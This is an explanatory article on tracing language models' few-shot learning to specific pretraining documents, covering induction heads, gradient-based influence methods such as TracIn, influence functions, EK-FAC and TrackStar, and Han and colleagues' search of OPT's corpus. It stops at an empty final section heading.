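# Attributing few-shot ability in language models to specific pretraining documents

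## Few-shot ability and the question of where it was learned

Few-shot ability, also called in-context learning, is a language model's ability to do a task better by using worked examples in its prompt. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change. The ability became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which could translate or do small sums after a handful of examples. Researchers often call it emergent, which here means at least that nobody trained the model for it directly. Attempts to trace it to its source belong to training data attribution, a field that estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour.

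Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, illustrate the puzzle by setting a prompt for sorting news beside a passage of ordinary training text. A prompt of that kind looks like this:

> Headline: Chipmaker unveils a faster processor. Topic: Technology
> 
> Headline: Senate puts off its vote on the budget. Topic: Politics
> 
> Headline: Phone company to launch a new tablet. Topic: ____

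A capable model fills the blank with "Technology". The passage beside it comes from the training data of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. In it, a football fan argues that the Chiefs would have won a game if their running back Charles had stayed on the field, then defends the back-up who replaced him. The passage contains no headlines, topic labels, or series of questions with answers. Yet training on an enormous amount of such text produces a model that can sort headlines by topic.

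### What training asks for

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of documents, by having it predict each token from the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly the prediction went. For a text w it is

L(w) = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

so a token to which the model gave a high probability adds little and a surprising token adds a lot. The training procedure then computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter that together give the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. A copy of the parameters saved at some point along the way is a checkpoint.

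Developers usually cut the corpus into fixed-length blocks, called training sequences, before training. In the data that Han and colleagues used, each sequence was 2,048 tokens long. A sequence can contain part of one long document or several short documents joined together. Attribution methods mostly score training sequences, so calling their results "documents" is often imprecise.

A demonstration is one worked example in a prompt, an input with its answer. The loss on a few-shot task can be defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, given the demonstrations and the new input. Researchers can compare a task with a training sequence only because this loss is the same kind of quantity as the pretraining loss, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer. But pretraining is not designed to minimise the few-shot loss, and although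 some passages in a web corpus may resemble a list of demonstrations, they do so by chance.

A prompt can even conflict with the patterns a model has learned. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Wikipedia biographies typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so after "German" a model trained on them should predict something like "physicist", but the prompt moves to another person's name. The whole sequence is therefore improbable given the training data, yet GPT-3 still gives its highest probability to "Polish".

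### Induction heads

One possible mechanism for few-shot ability is simple copying. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied heads that complete the pattern "A B … A" with "B". They define an induction head as one that, when given a sequence of random tokens repeated twice, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability that the same token will follow again.

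The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each position about which token came just before it. The induction head then attends to a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. An ordinary model with a single layer cannot do this, because it has no second layer to use the first one's output. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model with induction heads easily completes "Durs" with "leys" once the name has occurred. It also does worse on the first "Mrs Potter" than it did before it had induction heads, because "Mrs" has always been followed by "Dursley" up to that point.

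The rule works for any A and B, so it is a simple form of learning from context. Olsson and colleagues conjecture that larger models run a fuzzier version, in which A′ B′ … A leads to B when A′ is only similar to A. They found some anecdotal support in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that passed the literal copying test also handled a toy task similar to sorting headlines, in which lines pairing a month with a fruit had the label 1, lines pairing a colour with an animal had the label 2, and so on. When a label was due, about 65 per cent of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the right category.

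### Two measures under one name

The most direct way to measure few-shot ability is to compare a model's task accuracy with and without demonstrations in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead used the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token of ordinary texts minus the average loss at the 50th. This score requires no tasks or demonstrations. If later tokens are easier to predict, the model is using the earlier text, so a more negative score is better. Later authors reverse the sign.

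The score behaves oddly for a measure of few-shot ability. In their models, it rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and an improvement of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about one and a half times as probable.) The score hardly changed after that, and it was nearly equal for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. This is partly because the score is the difference in loss between token 50 and token 500. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens or so, and an improvement present at both positions cancels out.

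Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared few-shot accuracy with the loss-based score in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Besides induction heads, they studied function vector heads, whose output contains a compact representation of the task. Adding that representation to a model's computation can restore correct answers even when the demonstrations have shuffled labels. Some heads function partly as both kinds, so the cleaner comparison disables heads of one kind while sparing the strongest of the other. In that comparison, disabling function vector heads cut few-shot accuracy substantially, while disabling induction heads did about as much harm as disabling heads at random, at least in models above a billion parameters. On the loss-based score, disabling induction heads did more harm in models above 345 million parameters,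 though the gap shrank with size. They conclude that the two scores "measure two very different things".

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) intervened during training, because disabling parts of a finished model does not show what was needed during training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. One was trained in the usual way, and the other without any loss at positions where copying from an earlier repetition would have given the right token. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss.

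The second model copied poorly. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent below the ordinary model's, and its loss-based score worsened during training. They then tested both models on 34 tasks such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where a model must produce an answer rather than copy one.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary training | Copying signal removed |
|---|---|---|
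| Usual demonstrations | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer kept out of the demonstrations | 15.1% | 22.1% |

These accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind. Still, anyone who tracked only the score would have concluded that in-context learning was getting worse.

Copying does matter for some prompts. On three sentence-level tasks with the usual demonstrations, accuracy was 39.2 per cent for the ordinary model and 9.4 per cent for the poor copier. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the prompt, the poor copier did better than the ordinary model. A model could also copy its answer to the headline prompt above, which already contains the word "Technology". A training document that strengthens copying might therefore improve the score and the accuracy on headlines without improving accuracy on capital cities. An attribution result for one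 measure needs separate evidence before it can be applied to the other.

### What it means for a document to be responsible

The football comment plainly does not resemble the headline task, so the claim that it is partly responsible for the model's success with headlines would be false if it meant that the two are alike. Resemblance would tell us little about whether the document contributed anyway, because a document can look just like a task without having changed the model much.

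The claim could also mean that giving the document more weight would improve the model now. In this sense, Han and colleagues searched OPT's corpus for the data that would help most "if upweighted". Influence functions similarly estimate how a model's loss would change if one training example counted slightly more. Oddly, this reading also fits texts from outside the corpus. Anyone can compute the gradient of a page written this morning, and extra training on that page might well help the model, although the page was not part of its original training.

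On the counterfactual reading, which is closest to ordinary speech, a model learned an ability from a document if the ability would be weaker had the model never seen that document. A document's leave-one-out effect is the change in the model's behaviour after retraining without it. Nobody can retrain a large model once per document, so experimenters remove documents in groups and work with small models.

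A document can satisfy one of these readings but not another. A news archive with topic labels closely resembles the headline task, but removing it would have no detectable effect if the corpus holds thousands of similar archives. A text that taught the model to match tokens early in training may produce almost no gradient in the finished model, which by then predicts it well. Han and colleagues acknowledge that data they did not identify as supportive for the final model may have been supportive at earlier checkpoints.

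The counterfactual reading also gives different results at different points in training. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ranked training sequences by their estimated influence on induction heads, then retrained small models with the top-ranked sequences removed or repeated. Removing the sequences delayed the heads, but the models ended up at comparable levels, and Chen and colleagues call the eventual formation of the heads a "collective property" of the training data at large. On the counterfactual reading, then, the top-ranked sequences were responsible for the heads halfway through training but barely responsible by the end.

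### Where the documents should come from

Theories of what demonstrations do lead to different expectations about which documents a search should find. On the account of Xie and colleagues, demonstrations help the model work out which of the things it already knows is in play. They suppose that a hidden concept governs each training document, as the conventions of a biography govern the order of name, nationality and occupation. To predict well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt sets off the same inference:

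p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

With n demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one scales as exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio of the wrong concept to the right one per demonstration. If r converges to a negative value, the weight of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially and the prediction comes to depend on the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when each demonstration adds more evidence about the concept than is lost through the unnatural joins between demonstrations. The proof holds for an idealised corpus generated by hidden Markov models. They also trained small networks on synthetic text of that kind and found that the hidden concepts were crucial for in-context learning to appear.

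*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar view by experiment. The study tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, and replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. Performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The models had apparently learned which labels go with which inputs, such as "positive" with a glowing review, from pretraining rather than from the demonstrations, which showed what sort of text and what labels to expect. However, random labels lowered performance by nearly 14 points in the worst pairing of model and dataset, and the paper notes later work in which systematically reversed labels reduced performance substantially.

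Han and colleagues explain what each account of few-shot learning implies for a search for supporting documents. If demonstrations help the model locate a topic or task it already knows, the supporting documents should share the task's domain, which for headlines is news. If demonstrations instead work through a copying mechanism of the kind Olsson and colleagues describe, any text that exercises the mechanism can support the ability, and its domain should not matter.

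The accounts support these predictions less strongly than they first appear to. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, a concept is a pattern of transitions that need not be tied to one subject. A model could learn to follow a name with an attribute from biographies or from team sheets. Min and colleagues also found that format mattered a great deal, and a model could learn to pair inputs with labels from text on any subject. The accounts are also compatible with each other. Fuzzy copying works only if the model recognizes that a new headline is similar to an earlier one, and it presumably learned to recognize this from text about the topics in the headlines.

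Testing the predictions in a finished model is also difficult because the location account concerns the data the model needed earlier in training, whereas a gradient search finds data that would help it now. A model already trained on a lot of news may gain nothing from more of it, so the search could return other material even if the location account were correct. A list made up mostly of news articles would be easier to interpret, because a pure copying account does not predict one.

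## How a gradient becomes a score for a training document

A gradient-based search scores each training sequence by combining its gradient with the gradient of a query. The query is a test input together with some measure of the model's behaviour on it, usually the loss. The simplest way to combine the two gradients follows from a single training step.

### One step of gradient descent

Let θ be the model's parameters, z a training sequence and q the query. Write g_z and g_q for the gradients of their losses at θ. In plain gradient descent, a training step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters to

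θ′ = θ − η g_z.

If the step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters:

L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ) ≈ g_q · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_q · g_z).

The dot product g_q · g_z is the sum of the parameter-by-parameter products of the two gradients. If it is positive, a step that improves the prediction of z also improves the answer to q. The formula doesn't include wording or topic, so a comment about football can score well for a task about headlines.

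Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) turned this into a method called TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The ideal version measures how much the query's loss fell at every step that used z. Summed over all training examples, these amounts equal the total drop in the query's loss over training. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version computes the dot product at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the learning rate, and adds the results.

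The small-step approximation itself introduces little error. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss at each step. But large models are rarely trained by plain gradient descent on one sequence at a time. They are trained on batches, which are easy to account for because a batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients. They are also trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each component of the gradient, so the formula has to be adjusted to match.

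The choice of checkpoint matters more. Developers often release only the final checkpoint, and a dot product computed there estimates the effect of one hypothetical extra step at the end of training. In the digit experiment, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint were, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

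Papers use different sign conventions for these scores. From here on, a positive score means that more weight on the document would lower the query's loss.

### Cosine similarity

Many searches divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g_q, g_z) = (g_q · g_z) / (‖g_q‖ ‖g_z‖).

For a single query, dividing by ‖g_q‖ doesn't change the ranking of documents, but dividing by ‖g_z‖ can, because it discards how far a gradient step on the document would move the parameters.

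The gradient's magnitude is discarded because training examples with very large gradients would otherwise rank near the top for many different queries, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. A sequence can have a large gradient because it is long or because the model predicts it badly, as with a garbled page, and neither has much to do with the query.

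However, a document's real effect also depends on the length of its gradient. If a model already predicts a sequence almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and more training on the sequence would change almost nothing, yet the gradient's cosine with the query can still be 1.

### The influence function

The dot product accounts for one training step on one document and leaves out the rest of the corpus. That step may make the model fit other training sequences slightly worse, and further training would undo part of the change. An influence function estimates where the parameters would settle if z had slightly more weight in training and training ran to completion. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning.

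Their derivation starts from the average training loss over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise it, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now give z a small extra weight ε and minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient must again be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

For a small Δ, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the training loss curves around θ̂. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, only HΔ remains. In the second term, moving from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ makes a difference of order ε times Δ, which is small enough to drop. This leaves HΔ + ε g_z ≈ 0, and therefore

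Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_z.

Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss, −ε g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z. With the sign convention above, the score is

score(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Removing z from the corpus corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the formula predicts that the query's loss would rise by score/n. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative of the query's loss with respect to ε, so their influence values have the opposite sign to this score.

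If H is the identity matrix, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. Otherwise, the inverse Hessian divides the gradients' agreement in each direction by the curvature of the training loss in that direction. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Extra weight on z shifts the parameters very little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move there would raise the loss on the rest of the data, but it shifts them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

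"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" illustrates the effect of the inverse Hessian with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. With it, many of the 7s turned out to hurt too.

### Three documents, three rankings

As an example, a model has two parameters and a query's gradient is (1, 1). The Hessian of the training loss is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second.

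| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | **3** | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | **1** | 1.1 |
| C | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.71 | **1.5** |

Document A has the highest dot product because its gradient is long. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on A would lower the query's loss by about 0.03, twice as much as a step on C. B has the highest cosine because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's. A and C have the same cosine, although A's gradient is twice as long as C's.

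C has the highest influence score. A affects only the first parameter, which the rest of the corpus tightly constrains, so its score falls from 3 to 0.3. C affects only the second parameter, so its score stays at 1.5.

All of the rankings are calculated correctly. Someone choosing the next training step should pick A, and someone who could reweight the corpus and train to the end should pick C. Readers therefore need to know which score produced a list of "most influential documents" to interpret it.

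### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes the model has converged, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Developers stop training large models well before that point because more training is expensive and can lead to overfitting. Part of the change in the parameters after retraining therefore comes from training for longer rather than from z.

The formula also needs a unique minimum. Large networks usually have many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well, and the random starting values affect which of them training reaches. The formula follows the minimum nearest to the current parameters, but retraining from scratch may reach a different one.

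Finally, the Hessian must be invertible, with positive curvature in every direction. In a neural network, the curvature may be zero or negative in some directions. Zero curvature means dividing by zero. Negative curvature can give a score the wrong sign. If the second entry of the Hessian in the example were −0.5 instead of 1, document C would score −3, a score that would mark C as harmful even though a training step on it lowers the query's loss.

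The usual repair has two parts. One is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. With the usual loss functions, G never has negative curvature. The other is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry so that no divisor is zero:

score(z, q) = g_qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g_z,

where I is the identity matrix. Damping can change the result. In the three-document example, C leads as long as λ is below 8. At exactly 8 all three documents score one sixth, and above 8 the order is A, B, C, the same as for the dot product.

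Measurements on real models suggest that damping outweighs the curvature in nearly all directions. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) estimated the Gauss-Newton Hessian of an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. The steepest direction had a curvature of about 780, and the average was about 0.00001. They use λ = 5 to illustrate their recommended settings. Given these figures, at most about 2,400 of the 1.3 billion directions can have a curvature above 5. In all the others, the score divides by a number between 5 and 10, so it is close to a rescaled dot product. The few steep directions may still matter a great deal, because training updates line up with them, according to earlier work cited by Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*.

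### What the damped score estimates

Researchers had often judged influence functions by their match with leave-one-out retraining, and in neural networks the match was often poor. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained model.
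- Damping keeps the parameters near their current values.
- Retraining an unconverged model also trains it further.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software inverts the matrix only approximately.

The last two are calculation errors. The other three arise because the score and the retraining experiment measure different things, and they accounted for most of the mismatch in the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested. All five were small in logistic regression, where the derivation's assumptions hold.

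They then defined the quantity that the damped score does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the finished parameters θˢ and choose θ to minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and D measures how far that output is from the finished model's. The middle term reduces z's influence by lowering its weight, while the other two keep the model as close as possible to the finished one by penalising changes in its predictions on the training data and in its parameters.

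To test this, they deleted one randomly chosen training example at a time, 20 in all, and compared the predicted change in test loss with three ways of actually producing it. The correlations for five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
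| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, the individual numbers in the first two columns are not very informative, but they show no sign of a consistent relationship. The last column is high throughout. Bae and colleagues also trained a two-layer language model, and incomplete training accounted for the largest part of the mismatch in that model.

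Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network that had not converged. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they started retraining from its already trained parameters. They also looked at the 100 most influential examples, whose effects are easier to tell from noise than those of random examples.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, and that this is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled data. It is less suited to finding the origin of an ability, because the proximal Bregman response starts from a model that already has the ability and penalises departures from it. It therefore corresponds to the reading of "responsible" on which more weight on a document would help the model now. Grosse,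 Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect such scores to miss "the formation of complex circuits" during training, and induction heads are such a circuit. Methods that differentiate through the whole training run should come closer to the counterfactual reading, but they need much more computation when there are many queries.

### Approximating the curvature of a large model

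A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The older solution is an iterative solver, which finds H⁻¹g_q through repeated small corrections without writing out H. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 500 corrections for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and 2,000 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The solver must be run again for each new query.

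Schioppa and colleagues instead keep only the directions with the greatest curvature, where inversion is easy. They also show that the flat directions cause trouble because the effect of random errors in the estimated Hessian grows rapidly as the curvature gets smaller. But leaving directions out can change which document ranks first. In the three-document example, keeping only the steeper direction would give A a score of 0.3, B a score of 0.1, and C, which previously ranked first, a score of 0.

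#### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) to compute influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer as independent of the others, which splits one enormous matrix into smaller blocks. These blocks are still too large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has a trillion entries.

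The next simplification uses the fact that a layer's gradient for a single token is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently, so it can build the block from two matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. In the example layer, each matrix has only a million entries. Together they give the directions in which EK-FAC measures the curvature.

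The method then goes through the data again and measures the average squared gradient along each of these directions, a step called the eigenvalue correction. It can then multiply a gradient by the inverse of the damped matrix by rotating the gradient into these directions, dividing each component by its measured curvature plus λ, and rotating back.

Grosse and colleagues applied this only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention parameters as fixed. They acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence. The omission could be serious for few-shot ability, because induction heads and function vector heads are attention heads.

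Once the method has fitted the curvature, most of the remaining compute goes to training gradients. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did, and the simplest procedure repeats this for every query. Scoring only sequences that share words with the query reduces the work, but excludes any document that helps without resembling the query. Grosse and colleagues also kept compressed versions of many query gradients in memory, which let them use each training gradient to score hundreds of queries.

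The score also splits into a contribution from each token and layer, because a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens and EK-FAC treats each layer separately. A high score for a sequence of several joined documents may come mostly from one phrase in one of them. The split is approximate because the gradient at each token also depends on the tokens around it.

#### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues compress the training gradients so that they need to compute them only once. Their method, TrackStar, turns each gradient into a short list of numbers in four stages:

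1. Divide every component by its typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated during training.
2. Multiply by a random matrix that reduces the billions of components to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products.
3. Correct the result with the autocorrelation matrix R, by multiplying it by R^(−1/2).
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two lists. The matrix R is the sum, over many examples, of the outer product of each compressed gradient with itself. R is large in directions where many examples have large gradients, so it stands in for the curvature. The correction shrinks gradients along those directions.

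The last stage turns the score into a cosine, which can change the ranking again. If we replace R with the Hessian from the three-document example, the scores are 0.30 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.95 for C. B moves back ahead of C because its gradient still points in exactly the same direction as the query's.

Chang and colleagues used this method to search all 160 billion tokens of the corpus for a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that many top results resembled the test questions only in their template, so they also built the gradients of those questions into R, which shrinks whatever the questions have in common. This makes sense for tracing facts but could backfire for few-shot ability, because all the test prompts share the layout of their demonstrations, and that layout may be part of what the model uses.

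#### The cost in passes over the data

One pass goes through every sequence under consideration once. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports what it takes to fit the main approximations, including K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

| Method | Fitting the curvature | Scoring the sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product or cosine | None | One pass per checkpoint |
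| Iterative solver | None, but hundreds or thousands of steps per query | One pass per batch of queries |
| K-FAC | One pass | One pass per batch of queries |
| EK-FAC | Two passes | One pass per batch of queries |
| TrackStar | One pass over the gradients | One pass, which serves all later queries |

Compressing and storing the gradients would also let the other methods reuse a scoring pass. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with K-FAC but left out the eigenvalue correction because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve the results. Researchers can also fit the curvature on a sample of the corpus. Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling parameters close to the trained ones.

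### Choosing a query for an ability

All these formulas need a query with a gradient. For a single fact, the obvious choice is the loss on the right answer. But an ability covers many prompts, and researchers usually measure it by accuracy, which has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the parameters almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

The most direct substitute is the loss on the answer after a set of demonstrations, averaged over many prompts. This loss covers only the answer's tokens, but the demonstrations still affect its gradient because the model uses them to predict the answer. Some methods use the log-odds of the right answer instead.

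This query mixes the use of demonstrations with everything else that makes an answer likely. An article about phone makers might raise the probability of "Technology" after a headline about a new tablet, with or without demonstrations in the prompt. The article would then get a high score without contributing to few-shot learning.

Subtracting the loss without demonstrations removes this shared part. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so for dot products and influence functions

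score(z, difference) = score(z, with demonstrations) − score(z, without demonstrations).

If the article about phone makers lowers both losses by the same amount, it now scores zero. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score is a similar difference, between the loss late in a text and the loss early in it. Sindlinger and colleagues isolate points of grammar the same way, by subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for a nearly identical correct one.

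The difference between the two scores can also mislead. A document that scores 0 with demonstrations and −2 without them gets a difference of 2, although it only makes the model worse at answering without demonstrations. Looking at both scores as well as the difference is safer. The difference also loses its exact meaning when the scores are cosines, because each score is then divided by a different number.

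The query could also be a quantity inside the model, such as the attention that an induction head pays to the right earlier token. Grosse and colleagues give the influence formula for any measurable quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters. Using the negative of that attention as the loss preserves the sign convention. Chen and colleagues used a query of this general kind to rank training sequences by their influence on induction heads.

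Such a query can be more specific than a loss. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found that the ordinary loss led to examples about generic concepts in the test prompt, while a measure based on the concept of interest found the relevant examples more directly. But this approach requires evidence that the component contributes to the ability. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that in a model above a billion parameters, a document that strengthens induction heads may do little for few-shot accuracy.

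## Searching OPT's pretraining corpus for documents that support few-shot learning

In 2023, Han and colleagues published what appears to be the first search of a real pretraining corpus for individual sequences that support few-shot learning. Two studies from 2022 could not identify particular pieces of text, because Shin and colleagues compared models trained on different whole corpora, and Chan and colleagues trained models on synthetic sequences of images and labels.

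The search method, ORCA-ICL, adapts ORCA, which Han and Tsvetkov developed in 2022 to find pretraining data that supported BERT's answers to prompts without demonstrations. BERT is an older language model that fills in missing words. For ORCA-ICL, Han and colleagues added demonstrations to the prompts and used OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that predicts text from left to right.

### How the search works

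The search starts with 500 labelled examples of one task, balanced across the labels. Each example becomes a few-shot prompt. The gradient of the summed few-shot losses then serves as a guide. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the guide gradient, and the gradient of the pretraining loss for every candidate sequence, at the original model.
2. Select the 400 sequences whose gradients have the highest cosine with the guide.
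3. Train the original model on those sequences once.
4. Compute a new guide gradient at the slightly changed model.
5. Select 400 sequences by their cosine with the new guide, then train the original model afresh on everything selected so far.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, for up to five rounds of selection in all.

Five rounds give at most 2,000 sequences. With 16 sequences in each batch, the final model is at most 125 small updates away from the original.

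The candidates' gradients come from the original model in every round, and only the guide changes. But the effect of one more training step depends on a sequence's gradient at the current model. The two gradients should be similar after so few updates, but this is an assumption of the method.

Han and colleagues search in several rounds to reduce noise. They add that repetition may also keep the search from choosing only data that favour one of the task's labels. For example, if the first 400 sequences push the model towards answering "positive" to every film review, its loss on negative reviews rises. Those reviews then contribute more to the next guide gradient, so the second round searches for sequences that push the model towards "negative".

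### The corpus and the tasks

Han and colleagues searched 2.5 million sequences, or about 5 billion of the 180 billion tokens in OPT's corpus (3 per cent). Their software processed four sequences in each backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient), so every group of four received a single score. One sequence with a strongly matching gradient could therefore bring three unrelated ones into the selection. This grouping makes the selected set a less precise guide to which sequences help the model, though it also makes a gain from training on that set harder to achieve.

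The tasks came from Natural Instructions v2, a large public collection. Han and colleagues began with 48 classification tasks and kept the 17 on which demonstrations improved OPT's performance by at least 10 per cent. They then chose six typical ones:

- **SST-2:** whether a film review is positive or negative.
- **AG News:** the topic of a news item.
- **Story Cloze:** whether a story is coherent.
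- **SMS Spam:** whether a text message is spam.
- **Sentiment 140:** whether a tweet is positive or negative.
- **TweetQA:** whether an answer to a question about a tweet is correct.

Each prompt contained four randomly chosen demonstrations per label in shuffled order, or eight in total for a task with two labels. Han and colleagues left out the written task instructions that come with the collection, so the model had to infer the task from the demonstrations.

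### Accuracy after more training

To test a selection, they compared the model trained on it with the original model and with models trained on the same number of randomly chosen sequences. They repeated the random choice with five seeds. When the search and the test used the same task, Han and colleagues obtained these few-shot accuracies:

| Task | Original model | After selected data | After random data (± standard deviation) |
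|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.5% | **83.2%** | 75.9 ± 1.6% |
| AG News | 74.1% | **75.4%** | 73.8 ± 0.4% |
| Story Cloze | 66.1% | **67.5%** | 65.3 ± 1.5% |
| SMS Spam | 45.1% | **64.7%** | 46.6 ± 4.2% |
| Sentiment 140 | 67.2% | 66.7% | 66.0 ± 1.4% |
| TweetQA | 62.4% | 61.3% | 61.3 ± 0.8% |

Han and colleagues count a gain when the selected data beat the random average by more than one standard deviation, which happened on the four tasks in bold. The selected data beat random data by an average of 5.0 points across all six tasks, but the average falls to 2.4 without SMS Spam, where the gain was 18 points.

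They also tested each selection on the other five tasks. The selected data showed a gain by the same standard in 16 of these 30 combinations and did worse than random data by more than one standard deviation in five. Han and colleagues report that the selections for five of the six tasks helped on at least three tasks, but that count includes the task used for the search. The selections for Story Cloze and SMS Spam each helped on only two other tasks.

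Sequences selected for one task sometimes greatly improved accuracy on another. Those selected for AG News raised accuracy on SMS Spam to 59.2 per cent. Those selected for Story Cloze raised accuracy on Sentiment 140 to 69.9 per cent, although the sequences selected for Sentiment 140 itself left accuracy slightly below the original model's. The sequences selected for SMS Spam did worse than random data on SST-2, AG News and Sentiment 140. Han and colleagues conclude that the selected data are effective overall but that part of few-shot behaviour may be specific to a task.

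TweetQA's selection helped on only one task, SST-2. Han and colleagues conjecture that the patterns in TweetQA's demonstrations are harder to apply to a new input because the answers depend on facts rather than on features such as the wording of a positive review.

Selected data can beat random data without improving the model. Random data often lowered accuracy a little, perhaps because any extra training disturbs a finished model. Sequences selected for Story Cloze left accuracy on SST-2 at 75.3 per cent, just under the original 75.5, but this counts as a gain because random data lowered it to 72.5. The same is true of four of the 20 gains among all 36 results.

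### Choosing the best of five rounds

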